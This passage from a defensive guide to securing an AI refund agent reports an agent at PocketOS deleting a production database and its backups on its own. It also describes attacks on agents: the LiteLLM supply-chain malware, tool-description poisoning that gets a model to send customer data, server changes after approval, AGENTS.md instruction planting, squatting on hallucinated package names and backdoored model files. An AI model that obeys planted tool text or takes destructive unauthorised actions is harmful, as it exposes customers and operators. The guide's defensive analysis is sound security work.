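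According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an official-looking address that did not belong to the company. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) adds that the malware installed lasting backdoors and spread through Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers together). Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the malware after the package crashed inside his code editor, so better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

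Splitting the refund agent's tools into separate processes would not be enough to protect them from the start-up file. Even if issue_refund ran in its own process and never used LiteLLM, the hostile code would start there too if that process shared a Python installation with the runtime, and it could then read the payment key. To keep the key safe from this attack, the shop would have needed a separate installation for issue_refund, with its own short list of packages and no access from the runtime.

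### How long the March releases were available

LiteLLM says the bad versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the time from upload to quarantine as 2 hours and 32 minutes, which would put the quarantine at about 13:11 if the upload was at 10:39. Neither organisation explains the difference.

PyPI's figure is more credible. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and it received the first report of malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is later than the time LiteLLM gives for the quarantine. PyPI's download figures also fit the longer period. It counted over 119,000 downloads of the bad versions and estimates that developers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be about 68,000 installs of all versions in 40 minutes, far fewer than 119,000.

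FutureSearch published a lower count of 46,996 downloads, which probably covers only part of the period. PyPI's figures imply an average of about 780 bad downloads a minute, and at that rate it would take about an hour to reach 46,996. Neither download total is a count of victims, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly and one company can account for thousands of downloads.

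LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package with pip, Python's standard installer, between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the bad versions by 16:00. A team checking its build logs needs a safe outer limit more than an exact duration, because searching only the first 40 minutes of that window could miss an infected machine.

Many of those who installed the bad versions had not chosen to upgrade. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs specified no exact version and so received the newest one. Others got LiteLLM as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended on it, and 88% of them (roughly 2,050) had version rules that allowed the bad releases. This does not prove that anyone received a bad release through them, because an application can fix the exact versions of everything it installs. According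 to LiteLLM, agent frameworks and MCP servers are among the kinds of software that could have pulled it in. The shop might therefore have run LiteLLM without anyone there having heard of it.

Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with its dependencies, were safe from the malicious PyPI packages in March. LiteLLM had pinned those dependencies to specific versions, and the image's build did not use the malicious packages.

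Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive from the March credential theft and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. According to PyPI, such thefts lead to more attacks because attackers look for publishing keys on the machines of developers who install the malware, then use those keys to poison more packages. The same exposure of keys through Trivy had also led to malicious releases of the telnyx package.

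### LiteLLM in October 2026

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes how LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. LiteLLM routed releases through a private repository and signed its Docker images so that customers could check where they came from. Only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could publish. LiteLLM also switched to PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which replaces long-lived publishing keys with short-lived ones.

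The attacker got past these controls with the master key to a deployment of LiteLLM's experimental Agent Platform. Somebody had committed a configuration file containing the key to a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key, according to the root-cause analysis quoted in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026).

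On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the platform. LiteLLM had set up the platform to propose code changes on GitHub using a login token that belonged to the owner of the whole GitHub organisation, although a restricted account would have been enough. With the owner's token, the attacker could change every LiteLLM repository, and ran build jobs there that collected two engineers' tokens.

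In the week of the attack, the team had also relaxed the rule about the office laptop so that two engineers could send customers daily bug fixes. Any two engineers could then release a new version if one triggered it and the other approved it. On 21 October the attacker used two stolen tokens to do both. Requiring two people to release a version only helps if an attacker doesn't hold both people's credentials, and this attacker got both in the same break-in.

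The altered release job took its source code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, one hyphen away from the real BerriAI/litellm. LiteLLM (2026) confirms that its own pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0. The valid signature proved only that the file came from LiteLLM's pipeline. Socket, a security company, found the false repository name in the Docker image's build record, so customers could have rejected the image if their software had compared that name with the correct one.

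Early coverage gives a different account of the stolen tokens. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that they came from an internal server's logs, because the coding agent Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in text that LiteLLM recorded. LiteLLM has since said that parts of its early updates were wrong, and it treats the 23 October analysis as authoritative. Its warning about logs is still useful because it had seen tokens enter responses this way.

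| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How the attacker could publish | publishing credentials, probably stolen through Trivy | GitHub tokens, obtained with a leaked master key |
| Who or what published the files | the attacker, by direct upload | LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min by PyPI's account, about 40 min by LiteLLM's | 1 h 44 min |
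| Downloads from PyPI | over 119,000, or 46,996 by the lower count | about 49,000 |
| Code that ran without an import | only in 1.82.8 | yes |
| Official public Docker images | safe | malicious for 2 h 34 min |

The October attack also compromised the Docker images, which had been safe in March. The tags "latest" and "main-stable", which many automated systems use to fetch the newest image, pointed to the malicious one from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC. Only the private registry for paying enterprise customers was unaffected. A team that had learnt from March to rely on the official image would have been infected in October if it used one of those tags. It would have been safe in both months if it had pinned the exact image and package versions and waited a few days before any upgrade.

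The October malware searched more widely for AI credentials. It looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to read the provider keys stored in the LiteLLM proxy's database. About four and a half hours after the theft, the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense.

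Removing the malware also took some care, because the pip installer is itself a Python program and running it on an infected machine would start the hostile code again. LiteLLM advised users to delete the malicious files from the command line first, and preferably to rebuild the whole environment. Anyone who had installed the package had to replace their credentials too, since upgrading to a clean version doesn't stop an attacker from using a key they have already copied.

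### What a hostile package could do to the refund agent

If the shop had loaded the malicious LiteLLM into the refund agent's runtime, the attacker would have controlled the runtime and had the payment key. The shop is safer if LiteLLM runs as a proxy on a separate machine that has the model provider's key but not the shop's payment key. Hostile code there could still read every prompt and change every answer on its way back to the runtime. It could replace a proposed $39 refund with a call to update_payout_account, and the runtime would have no way to detect the change. The effect would be the same as if the model itself were compromised. The reports on the two attacks describe credential theft and remote control but no tampering of this kind, though a backdoor would have allowed it. The runtime's rule against changing the payout account would still block the call, as long as the rule and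 its enforcement ran outside the proxy.

This is a practical reason to treat the route to the model as untrusted, along with the model itself. Where a shop installs a package can matter more than how carefully it reads the package's code. Few small shops could have detected either attack by inspection, but any of them can keep the payment key out of the program that calls the model.

Using fewer packages helps too. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the equivalent index for JavaScript, and two on PyPI, including the official Python package for the model provider Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service with ordinary web requests and never loads that package. In response to the March attack, Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia, also recommended small custom solutions over long chains of dependencies. The shop would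 then have to write and maintain that code, and its own mistakes could be just as dangerous in something as intricate as encryption, so custom code is better suited to simple tasks such as sending a web request.

### Hostile text in a tool's description

In tool poisoning, the author of a tool hides instructions for the model in the tool's description. Suppose the shop adds a parcel-tracking server from an outside supplier, whose only tool is track_parcel. The description explains how to look up a parcel, but also says that the model must supply the customer's email address and order history so that the courier can verify the request. A model that follows this instruction will send private data to the supplier whenever it checks on a delivery.

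A hostile ticket affects only the conversations in which the agent reads it. This instruction is in the context of every conversation, so it can influence the model even if the model never calls track_parcel.

Malicious instructions are also harder for the model to recognise in a tool description than in a web page. Developers can train a model to treat instructions in a web page as suspicious, because there is rarely a good reason for them to be there, but a tool description has to tell the model what to do. "Always supply the order number" is a normal requirement, and "always supply the order history" has the same form. Telling them apart requires knowledge of what a courier needs from the shop, which the wording doesn't provide.

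Besides the description, such text can appear in argument names, the explanations attached to each argument and error messages, all of which may reach the model. A reviewer therefore needs to read exactly what the runtime will put into the context. The short summary on a supplier's website, or the tool's name in an approval window, may leave such text out.

If a server runs on the shop's own machine, the reviewer also has to worry about hostile code. In April 2026, the security vendor Ox Security warned that MCP's software kit starts such a server by running whatever command it receives, according to LiteLLM's advisory about its own fix (LiteLLM, 2026). Running the server on the supplier's machine avoids that danger, but then the shop can't inspect the code.

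### A server that changes after approval

Even a careful review covers only the server as it was that day. The server's operator can offer a harmless track_parcel tool for months, until many shops have approved it, and then change the tool's description. A criminal who buys or breaks into an honest supplier's server can do the same. LiteLLM's users faced the same problem when a package they had trusted for years became malicious within minutes.

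MCP allows the tool list to change because honest suppliers add tools and improve descriptions. But if the shop approved only the name track_parcel, a new description takes effect as soon as the host fetches the list, before anyone has read it.

The runtime can tie approval to the content instead. When a person approves a tool, the runtime stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact description and schema. It recomputes the hash each time it fetches the tool list. If the hash has changed, it withholds the tool from the model until someone has read the new text. Harmless edits will also trigger this, so if a supplier rewords its descriptions every week, the shop's staff may get used to approving changes without reading them.

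A matching hash shows only that the tool's description hasn't changed. The supplier can still change the code behind it, and the server could then copy the addresses it receives or return hostile text in place of a delivery date. The shop can't fingerprint code that runs on someone else's machine, but it can restrict what the server receives. If track_parcel accepts only a parcel number, in a format that leaves no room for an address, a change in the supplier's code exposes much less.

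### One tool interfering with another

All tool descriptions share the model's context, so the author of one tool can influence how the model uses the others. This allows attacks that reviewing each tool separately would miss.

One method is to get the model to call a hostile tool during tasks that don't need it. The supplier of track_parcel might write in its description that the model must confirm delivery before any refund. The model would then call track_parcel on every refund ticket, even when nobody asked about a parcel. The supplier can harvest data from these calls because the model fills in the arguments from what it has already read with get_order and read_ticket. Each tool stays within its own limits because the model carries the data between them.

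The supplier can also mislead the model by returning false information. If track_parcel falsely reports that a parcel went missing, the model may propose a full refund for goods that arrived. If it returns another order's number, the model may use that number in its next call to issue_refund. That call comes from the shop's own agent and uses a tool the shop trusts, so a log entry that records only the tool and its arguments won't show that the supplier chose the number.

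A more direct attack is to reuse the name of an existing tool. Suppose the supplier's server adds a second tool called get_order. A runtime that looks up tools by name in one table might replace the shop's version with the supplier's, or offer both and leave the choice to the model. The designer can prevent this by adding the server's name to every tool name and rejecting duplicates.

Reviewing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. The refund agent's six tools and track_parcel make 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs in which one tool's output might influence a call to the other. With 50 tools there are 2,450 pairs, not counting longer chains. Reviewers can more easily ask, for each outside supplier, what the worst possible text from that supplier could lead the model to send or spend. For track_parcel the answer should be very little, because neither a refund nor an email needs to depend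 on the supplier's text alone. The shop's own delivery records can confirm whether a parcel arrived.

### Code that plants text

Some attacks use hostile code to compromise a model. Coding agents commonly start work on a project by reading AGENTS.md, a file in which developers describe how to build the software and what conventions to follow. NVIDIA reported a case in which a dependency's code, run during an ordinary build, wrote such a file itself. The agent then treats the file's contents as the developers' instructions. Fan had warned more generally, after the March attack on LiteLLM, that every text file in an agent's context becomes a way to attack the agent.

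OpenAI replied that the technique added little risk beyond that of the compromised dependency. This argument is sound in the simplest setting, because code that can write a file in the project can usually also change the project's source or steal the developer's keys. An attacker with that much access has little need to manipulate a model.

But compromising the agent can give an attacker more access than compromising the build. A build might run in a closed container with no network access and no credentials, while the agent that later reads the project can publish code or send messages. An attacker who controls only the container can influence that agent by writing instructions into AGENTS.md. If somebody commits the file to a shared repository, it remains there after the bad package is deleted, and agents on other developers' machines will read it. A malware scanner that looks for hostile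 programs may not flag instructions written in plain English.

OpenAI's view therefore holds where the dependency and the agent have the same access, and weakens as the designer separates their access. A team that runs its builds in a container should stop the container from writing to instruction files, or have a person review any change to them. Otherwise, a malicious dependency could bypass the separation by writing instructions there, because an agent will read them.

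The refund agent doesn't read an AGENTS.md file, but it would have the same problem if a tool process could edit the file containing its standing instructions. The shop can store those instructions where only a deployment by its own staff can change them.

### Agents that choose their own dependencies

In the cases so far, a person or an automatic update selected the component. Coding agents now also select packages and tool servers themselves, and they can choose badly even when no attacker has influenced them.

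Models sometimes invent plausible names for packages that do not exist. If an agent tries to install one, the installation normally fails and the agent tries something else. But an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one on a public index. The next agent that invents the name and tries to install the package will get the attacker's code, even if no one has sent the agent a hostile message. PyPI receives 700–800 new projects a day, and most of the malware it deals with arrives as new packages, many with names close to those of popular ones. Registering an invented name is a similar attack, but it relies on a model's mistake rather than a person's typo.

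A rule against installing very new packages helps against fresh registrations. PyPI gives three days as an example delay, which would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM versions, since each was available for only a few hours. The rule is weaker against an invented name, because the attacker can register the package months in advance, and a package that nobody downloads may go unreported in that time.

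Deprecated tool servers cause a related problem, because a model's training data may predate the developers' decision to abandon an MCP server. The agent may then recommend or install a server whose known flaws nobody will fix. If someone else takes over the abandoned server's name, the agent may install a stranger's program in place of the trusted original. The agent cannot detect such a change without checking a current source.

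A second model that reviews these choices may share the first one's mistaken memory. A list of approved packages and servers does not depend on memory, and an agent can still propose additions for a person to consider. A team that tries out new libraries every day would find the wait for approval annoying, and might prefer to let the agent install freely in a disposable environment without credentials.

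The refund agent has no tool for installing software, and no customer's ticket should require one. The shop is more exposed while it builds and updates the agent. If its developers use a coding agent to add parcel tracking, the coding agent might invent a package name that an attacker has registered. A developer who installs the package without checking it could put the attacker's code in the same process as the payment key.

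## Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written statement of what a system must protect, what an attacker can do to it, and which parts must work for the protection to hold. It lets a reviewer match each control to an attack. For example, pinning package versions doesn't protect against a hostile ticket, nor does a limit on refunds help if a payment key is stolen, so a team that has done only one of these may think it is safer than it is.

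*Building secure AI agents*, by the web hosting company Vercel, suggests first asking what the model could do if it ran exactly what the attacker writes. It advises developers to remove any capability that makes the answer unacceptable. The refund agent as it stands could send all the shop's takings to a stranger. The designer can find out which calls allow this kind of harm, and what would stop them, in six steps: list the assets, record whose authority each tool uses, list every source of text and code, name the trusted base, state the exclusions, and write a security objective that a test can check.

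### Assets and authority

The shop's most valuable asset is the money that goes into its payout account. It also has to protect the money it pays out in refunds, its customers' addresses and order histories, its payment key and other credentials, and its mailbox. The mailbox is easy to overlook, but customers are far more likely to believe a fraudulent request for card details when it comes from the shop's real address.

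The designer then records whose authority each call uses, and how much of that authority a customer's ticket can justify.

| Tool | Authority behind the call | What a customer's ticket can justify |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | the shop's access to all tickets | reading that customer's own tickets |
| get_order | the shop's database login | reading that customer's own orders |
| issue_refund | the shop's payment key | a refund the shop owes that customer, to the original card |
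| update_payout_account | the owner's control of the shop's bank details | nothing |
| send_email | the shop's mailbox | a reply to that customer |
| fetch_url | the runtime's place on the shop's network | opening a public page, such as a courier's tracking page |

Vercel tells developers not to let the model do anything the user cannot. This rule works for an agent that shows clients their own sales figures. But customers cannot issue their own refunds, so a refund agent needs authority that its user lacks. The designer must then write down the limits that the user's permissions would otherwise set.

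A program can have authority because of the network it runs on, even without a password or key. A program on the shop's network may be able to open internal pages that outsiders can't reach, such as an administration panel. An attacker who chooses the address for fetch_url can use the runtime to open those pages. This attack is called server-side request forgery.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives an invented example of what can happen when nobody keeps track of this authority. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool inherits all of that access and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because every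 action carries the agent's own identity. A separate credential for each tool would have limited the attacker to what the compromised tool could do.

### Sources of text and code

The designer notes who can write to each source of text. Different parts of a single tool result can have different writers. When get_order returns an order, the shop's checkout software wrote the price and the customer wrote the delivery note, so a rule may rely on the price but not on the note. Owning a source doesn't make it trusted either. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, points out that a calendar isn't a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders, which is how the attack reached Gemini.

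The refund agent's other text comes from tickets, web pages, tool descriptions, error messages and the shop's standing instructions. The list should also include the model's own answers, because the model provider or a proxy between it and the agent can change them.

For code, the designer lists each component, the process it runs in, and the credentials that process has. The components are the runtime, the agent framework and its dependencies, the function behind each tool, any outside tool servers, and, if the organization hosts its own model, the program that loads the model file. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that some tools and agents load new packages while they run. A list made before launch will miss these packages, so the designer should either prevent the loading or assume that an attacker may gain control of the process that loads them.

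### The trusted base and the exclusions

If any part of the trusted base fails, the security claim may fail with it. For the refund agent, the trusted base consists of:

- the module that rules on each call, and the dispatcher that acts on the ruling
- the login system that connects a ticket to a customer's account
- the records of who placed each order, what they paid and what the shop has already refunded
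- the code and credentials behind the tools that move money or send data
- the payment provider.

This list of trusted components excludes the model and the outside text it reads. Designers may forget to include the login system. If the shop accepts tickets by ordinary email and identifies customers by the sender's address, a stranger can forge a customer's address. A rule that limits refunds to "this customer's orders" will then apply to the customer the stranger is impersonating.

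Dongol's paper gives a stricter example of how to state a trusted base. It analyses agents that follow a plan fixed before they read anything untrusted, and its proofs apply only if the runtime meets seven conditions. One of them, that a trusted program carries out the plan, has no equivalent in the refund agent, which has no fixed plan. The other six translate into questions for a reviewer:

- Does every tool call and every read of outside text go through the monitor, which decides one request at a time?
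- Does outside text enter the context only after the monitor has allowed the read?
- Can an attacker tell when the monitor refuses a request?
- Can an attacker observe the agent's internal steps, or any effect of showing a reply to the user, such as loading an image?
- Does a new session clear everything the model kept from untrusted text, including long-term memory?
- Can an attacker write to any source that the design treats as trusted?

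The shop might exclude from its threat model a thief who logs in with a customer's stolen password, a break-in at the payment provider, false statements in the agent's replies, and customers who lie about broken kettles. A lying customer can cheat a human support worker in the same way, and no check on tool calls can establish whether a kettle is broken. The shop still has to deal with these risks by other means, such as asking for a photograph or capping the number of refunds per customer.

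### A security objective that a test can check

For most agents, a suitable objective is that the runtime executes no call beyond what the user's request authorises. The objective is limited to executed calls because the designer assumes that the model will propose hostile ones. A tester can feed hostile calls to the runtime and count how many run. A goal such as "the agent resists prompt injection" would require testing the model, which the design does not rely on.

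Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a system for authorising agents' calls and use notation that makes the objective precise. At step *t* the model proposes a set of calls *C*ₜ, and a trusted controller lets a subset *E*ₜ run. If *A*ₜ is the set of calls that the request and the shop's records authorise at that step, the objective is

*E*ₜ ⊆ *A*ₜ for every step *t*.

The authorised set changes as the agent works. Before the agent refunds the kettle, *A*ₜ contains a $39 refund on order 4417. After the refund goes through, *A*ₜ no longer contains it, so an identical second call would violate the objective.

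The set also has to specify argument values. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. An injected message makes the agent propose the same payment to a different account. The tool and the amount are correct, so a list of permitted tools would let the payment through.

"Authorises" is narrower than "asks for". The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider has no right to order this. Similarly, a customer who demands a $900 refund for a $39 kettle is authorised to receive only $39, according to the shop's records.

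The send_email tool is the hardest to specify. A message can go to the right customer and still contain another customer's address, so the authorised set has to restrict where the contents come from as well as who receives them.

An agent that does nothing meets the objective. Dongol raises the same problem with his own security criterion, which a monitor could satisfy by denying every call. He says designers must check task completion separately. The shop therefore needs a second target, such as the share of valid refund claims that the agent settles without help.

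### Four levels of attacker

The objective stays the same whatever the attacker's power, but the measures that achieve it differ.

| Attacker | Example in the shop | Measures that address it | Measures that no longer suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plants text once | a hostile delivery note, written without seeing the result | a resistant model and filters, backed by checks on each call | warnings in the prompt alone |
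| 2. Adapts over many tries | a customer who rewrites tickets after seeing whether money arrives | checks on each call; limits on attempts and amounts; adaptive tests | a resistant model and filters |
| 3. Has a model that always obeys | every proposed call and argument is the attacker's choice | fewer tools and narrower arguments; authorisation of each call outside the model; limits on where data can go | anything that relies on the model's judgement |
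| 4. Runs code inside a tool process | a poisoned package in the process behind fetch_url | isolation of that process; separate credentials; control of dependencies | checks on calls, for anything the process can do by itself |

A design that withstands level 3 also withstands levels 1 and 2 for every harm that needs a forbidden call. If the runtime always blocks changes to the payout account, the number of tickets the attacker writes doesn't matter. Levels 1 and 2 still matter for harms that no rule catches, such as a false promise to a customer, because the shop's exposure to those harms depends on how often the model follows the attacker's instructions.

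At level 4, hostile code in the fetch_url process can't use a payment key that it can't reach, but it can return any text and so try to take over the model as well. Level 4 is therefore not simply a stronger form of level 3, and the shop needs isolation to contain the code as well as checks on calls to contain the model.

### Whether the cause of the compromise matters

Mellafe Zuvic argued in June 2026 for ignoring the cause of a compromise. His argument depends on the gate he built, ScopeGate, using only the proposed call, trusted facts about the session, and a policy the operator wrote in advance.

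This reasoning holds if the attacker can do harm only through proposed calls, if every call reaches the check, and if the attacker can't influence the session facts or the policy. The main causes of compromise can be tested against those conditions:

- **Prompt injection** meets them as long as text from tickets and web pages never becomes part of the policy.
- **A jailbreak** meets them if the policy depends on what the customer is entitled to.
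- **A poisoned tool description** meets them unless the shop generates its rules from tool descriptions, which would let a supplier write the rule for its own tool.
- **Backdoored weights** meet them unless the same model also writes the policy or judges the calls, in which case one trigger phrase could corrupt both the call and the check.

The argument fails for hostile code in the runtime, such as a malicious version of LiteLLM, because that code can act without proposing a tool call.

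One of Mellafe Zuvic's own examples, a poisoned model file, shows the limit of a gate outside the model. The file may have a backdoor in its weights, or it may run the attacker's code when a program loads it. The gate contains the backdoor, which can do damage only through a proposed call, but it doesn't contain the code. If the runtime loads the file, that code may be able to switch off the gate. His threat model says that the attacker controls "content, not code", so the argument is sound within its scope, but a team that remembers only the conclusion could easily apply it too widely. A shop that hosts its own model should load it in a separate process that doesn't have the payment key.

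If a tool process contains hostile code, whether the check on proposed calls applies depends on the harm. Code behind get_order can copy every order it has access to, even if the model proposes nothing. To steal money, it may still have to trick the model into proposing a refund, and the check would then apply. For any new attack, the designer can ask whether it needs a proposed call to cause the harm.

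The cause also affects how the shop recovers from an attack. The shop can keep a hostile ticket out of the context, but it would have to replace a backdoored model. After running a malicious package, it has to replace every credential the package could read. Its logs should therefore record where the context came from, even though the check on calls doesn't use the cause.

### What published threat models trust

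A designer who uses a published defence also accepts its assumptions. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns an agent's actions into a graph and checks the flow of data before each tool runs. The attacker it assumes knows which tools the agent has and adapts over several rounds. The paper calls the model "trusted", meaning that nobody has tampered with its training, although hostile text can still mislead it.

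| Threat model | Trusts | Attacker controls | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (AgentArmor) | the model's training; tools that behave as specified | emails, web pages and other content the agent processes | hostile tool code; tools that lie about their results; backdoors and poisoned training data |
| Li and colleagues (ToolFence) | the model's integrity; the user's authenticated request; the execution controller | tool results, tool descriptions, files and web pages | changes to the model, the request or the controller |
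| Mellafe Zuvic | the runtime, the tools and the operator's policy | content that can make the model propose any call | changes to framework or tool code; text the model writes to users |
| Dongol | the plan, the monitor and the trusted inputs | untrusted content, and how the model follows instructions in it | harmful actions that leak nothing; tool poisoning; agents that choose every call as they go |

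None of the four lets the attacker run code in the runtime, so a team that adopts any of them needs a separate defence against attacks like those on LiteLLM. Because their assumptions differ, the attack success rates of two defences aren't directly comparable, even on the same benchmark.

Some of these assumptions don't suit a support desk. Wang and colleagues exclude tools that misreport their output, but the shop has to allow for a parcel-tracking supplier that does this. Li and colleagues trust the authenticated request and have a separate language model turn it into rules. This is reasonable when an employee wants a bill paid, but in the shop the request may be hostile, and it would reach the model that writes the rules. ToolFence also accepts rules from the operator, and the shop would have to put its refund limits in those. Mellafe Zuvic's threat model fits the refund agent best, provided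 something else protects the tool code.

Dongol's model excludes the refund agent for two reasons. The agent chooses its calls as it goes, and a wrongful refund need not leak anything. His three axes for describing an attacker still help make the four levels more exact.

The observation axis covers what the attacker can see. One attacker sees only the contents and order of the messages that reach it, another also sees when each step happens, and a third sees which requests the monitor refuses. A customer can see emails and refunds and when they arrive. If the agent explains that it may not refund more than $39, the customer also learns of the refusal, which helps an attacker who adapts.

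The control axis covers which text the model treats as instructions and when it follows them. The injection axis covers what an instruction can do once the model follows it. It may produce a single call or a program of calls, or it may corrupt an answer that another part of the agent relies on. Dongol's model follows instructions on a schedule fixed in advance and doesn't react to refusals. A real model can respond to a refusal by making a different call, so level 3 has to allow for any sequence of calls.

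### Checking the draft against OWASP's list

A threat model built from one system's own components may miss problems that others have already met. The designer can check that the draft covers each entry in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, released in December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say in it that the entries respond to real incidents.

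| OWASP entry | Where it arises for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | tickets, delivery notes and web pages that redirect the model |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | a well-formed refund or email that the shop never authorised |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | one payment key that works for every order |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | the framework, its dependencies and outside tool servers |
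| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | a flaw in a tool that lets an argument run as code |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | old hostile lines in a ticket's thread |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | nowhere, until the shop adds a second agent |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | stock and accounting software that acts on each refund |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | staff who approve refunds on the strength of the agent's explanation |
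| ASI10 Rogue Agents | harmful calls with no attacker involved |

In this case, the list shows that the draft left out the software that acts on refunds and the staff who might approve large ones. A compromised model would write the explanation that those staff read, so the approval screen should show the order's price and refund history directly from the shop's records.

The entry on rogue agents covers harm that occurs without an attacker. In 2026, some AI laboratories' own agents exceeded their authorised scope without outside direction. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that an agent at PocketOS, a software company, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted the production database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.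 The shop's objective already covers such cases because it limits executed calls whether or not an attacker is involved.

OWASP had earlier warned of "excessive agency". The corresponding design principle, least agency, is to give an agent no more freedom to decide and act than its job needs. Least privilege limits what the agent can reach, while least agency also limits what it may do there on its own. If two refund agents have the same tools and credentials, but one pays refunds by itself and the other only drafts them for staff, the second has less agency. Every refund ticket requires an order lookup, so the shop could reduce agency further by having ordinary code do the lookup before the model starts.

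### Government guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend basing threat models on current lists of agent risks, such as those from OWASP's project and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They also advise organisations to test how they would contain and recover from a compromised agent, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Making small refunds to the original card might count as low-risk, but the task is clearly not low-risk if the agent can also change the payout account.

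The guidance mixes measures that work against different attackers. A central policy decision for each action can withstand a model that always obeys the attacker, if the policy comes from outside the model. Having agents weigh how far to trust their sources, or having a second agent validate new tasks, depends on a model's judgement, so it belongs with the defences against levels 1 and 2. The agencies don't sort their advice by attacker, so the designer has to. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* quotes their conclusion that organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

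NIST was still gathering views in 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. IT Brew reports that NIST also published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation in February, and quotes one company's security chief calling the government's efforts "barely starting".

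### Common mistakes in a draft

Some mistakes in a threat model are visible in its wording. For example, "Data from internal systems is trusted" is too broad because it covers everything get_order returns, including the delivery notes that customers typed. The draft should instead name the trusted fields and the software that writes them.

The rule "Payouts go only to verified accounts" leaves out the source of the list of verified accounts. If the check reads the list from the record that update_payout_account edits, an attacker can change the record first and then pass the check. If a model compiles the list from emails, the attacker can write to it directly. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from model output, even indirectly or during earlier offline work, and that the policy stay fixed throughout a conversation. A draft can meet this requirement by naming the file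 that holds the list and the people who can change it.

The draft threat model should say that the runtime decides on each refund when the model proposes it, using the shop's current records. The wording "The agent has permission to issue refunds" suggests that this was decided once. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a support agent that received broad access at start-up and kept relying on stored authorisation decisions. After an attacker compromised its scheduling component, the agent could still use sensitive account functions, and the attacker moved on to the agents that handled billing and refunds.

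The draft can't count "The model has instructions never to reveal customer data" as a control at level 3, because the design assumes the model is hostile and could ignore them. The instructions are still worth keeping because they may reduce accidents. If nothing else stops the model from emailing one customer's address to another customer, the threat model should list that as an open risk.

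## Choosing which tools and arguments to expose

A compromised model can email one customer's address to another only because get_order returns any order and send_email accepts any address. Changing those two tools would remove most of the risk, even without a rule about what emails may contain. The designer can find changes like this by asking, as Vercel does, what is the worst a hostile model could do with each visible tool and each argument it accepts.

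OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls this result the "maximum completed effect", meaning the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If staff must approve a refund, the agent can't complete it alone. But requiring approval for outgoing messages doesn't undo what the agent has already read, so the designer has to consider what the agent can read as well as what it can do. For the refund agent, that means counting the exposure of every customer's order history as well as the loss of the shop's takings.

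### Rewriting the refund agent's tools

The table shows a narrower set of tools for the same job.

| Original tool | Replacement | What the model still chooses | What the runtime supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | read_ticket, with no arguments | nothing | the current ticket |
| get_order | get_order, with an order reference | which of this customer's orders to read | the customer |
| issue_refund | refund_item, with an item reference and a reason | the item, and a reason from a fixed list | the amount and the original card |
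| update_payout_account | none | nothing | nothing |
| send_email | reply_to_customer, with a message | the wording | the address |
| fetch_url | get_delivery_status, with an order reference | which of this customer's orders to check | the parcel number and the courier's web address |

No ticket justifies a change to the shop's bank details, so the agent gets no replacement for update_payout_account. The owner can change them on a page that the agent can't reach. The developer should delete both the function from the dispatcher's table and its description from the context, because a model can output a tool's name even when the context doesn't include it.

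The agent needs fetch_url mainly to check deliveries. The shop's own code can instead build the courier's web address and return one of a few fixed values, such as "in transit" or "delivered". The attacker then can't open a page on the shop's internal network or get a web page's text into the context.

### Why general tools are hard to limit

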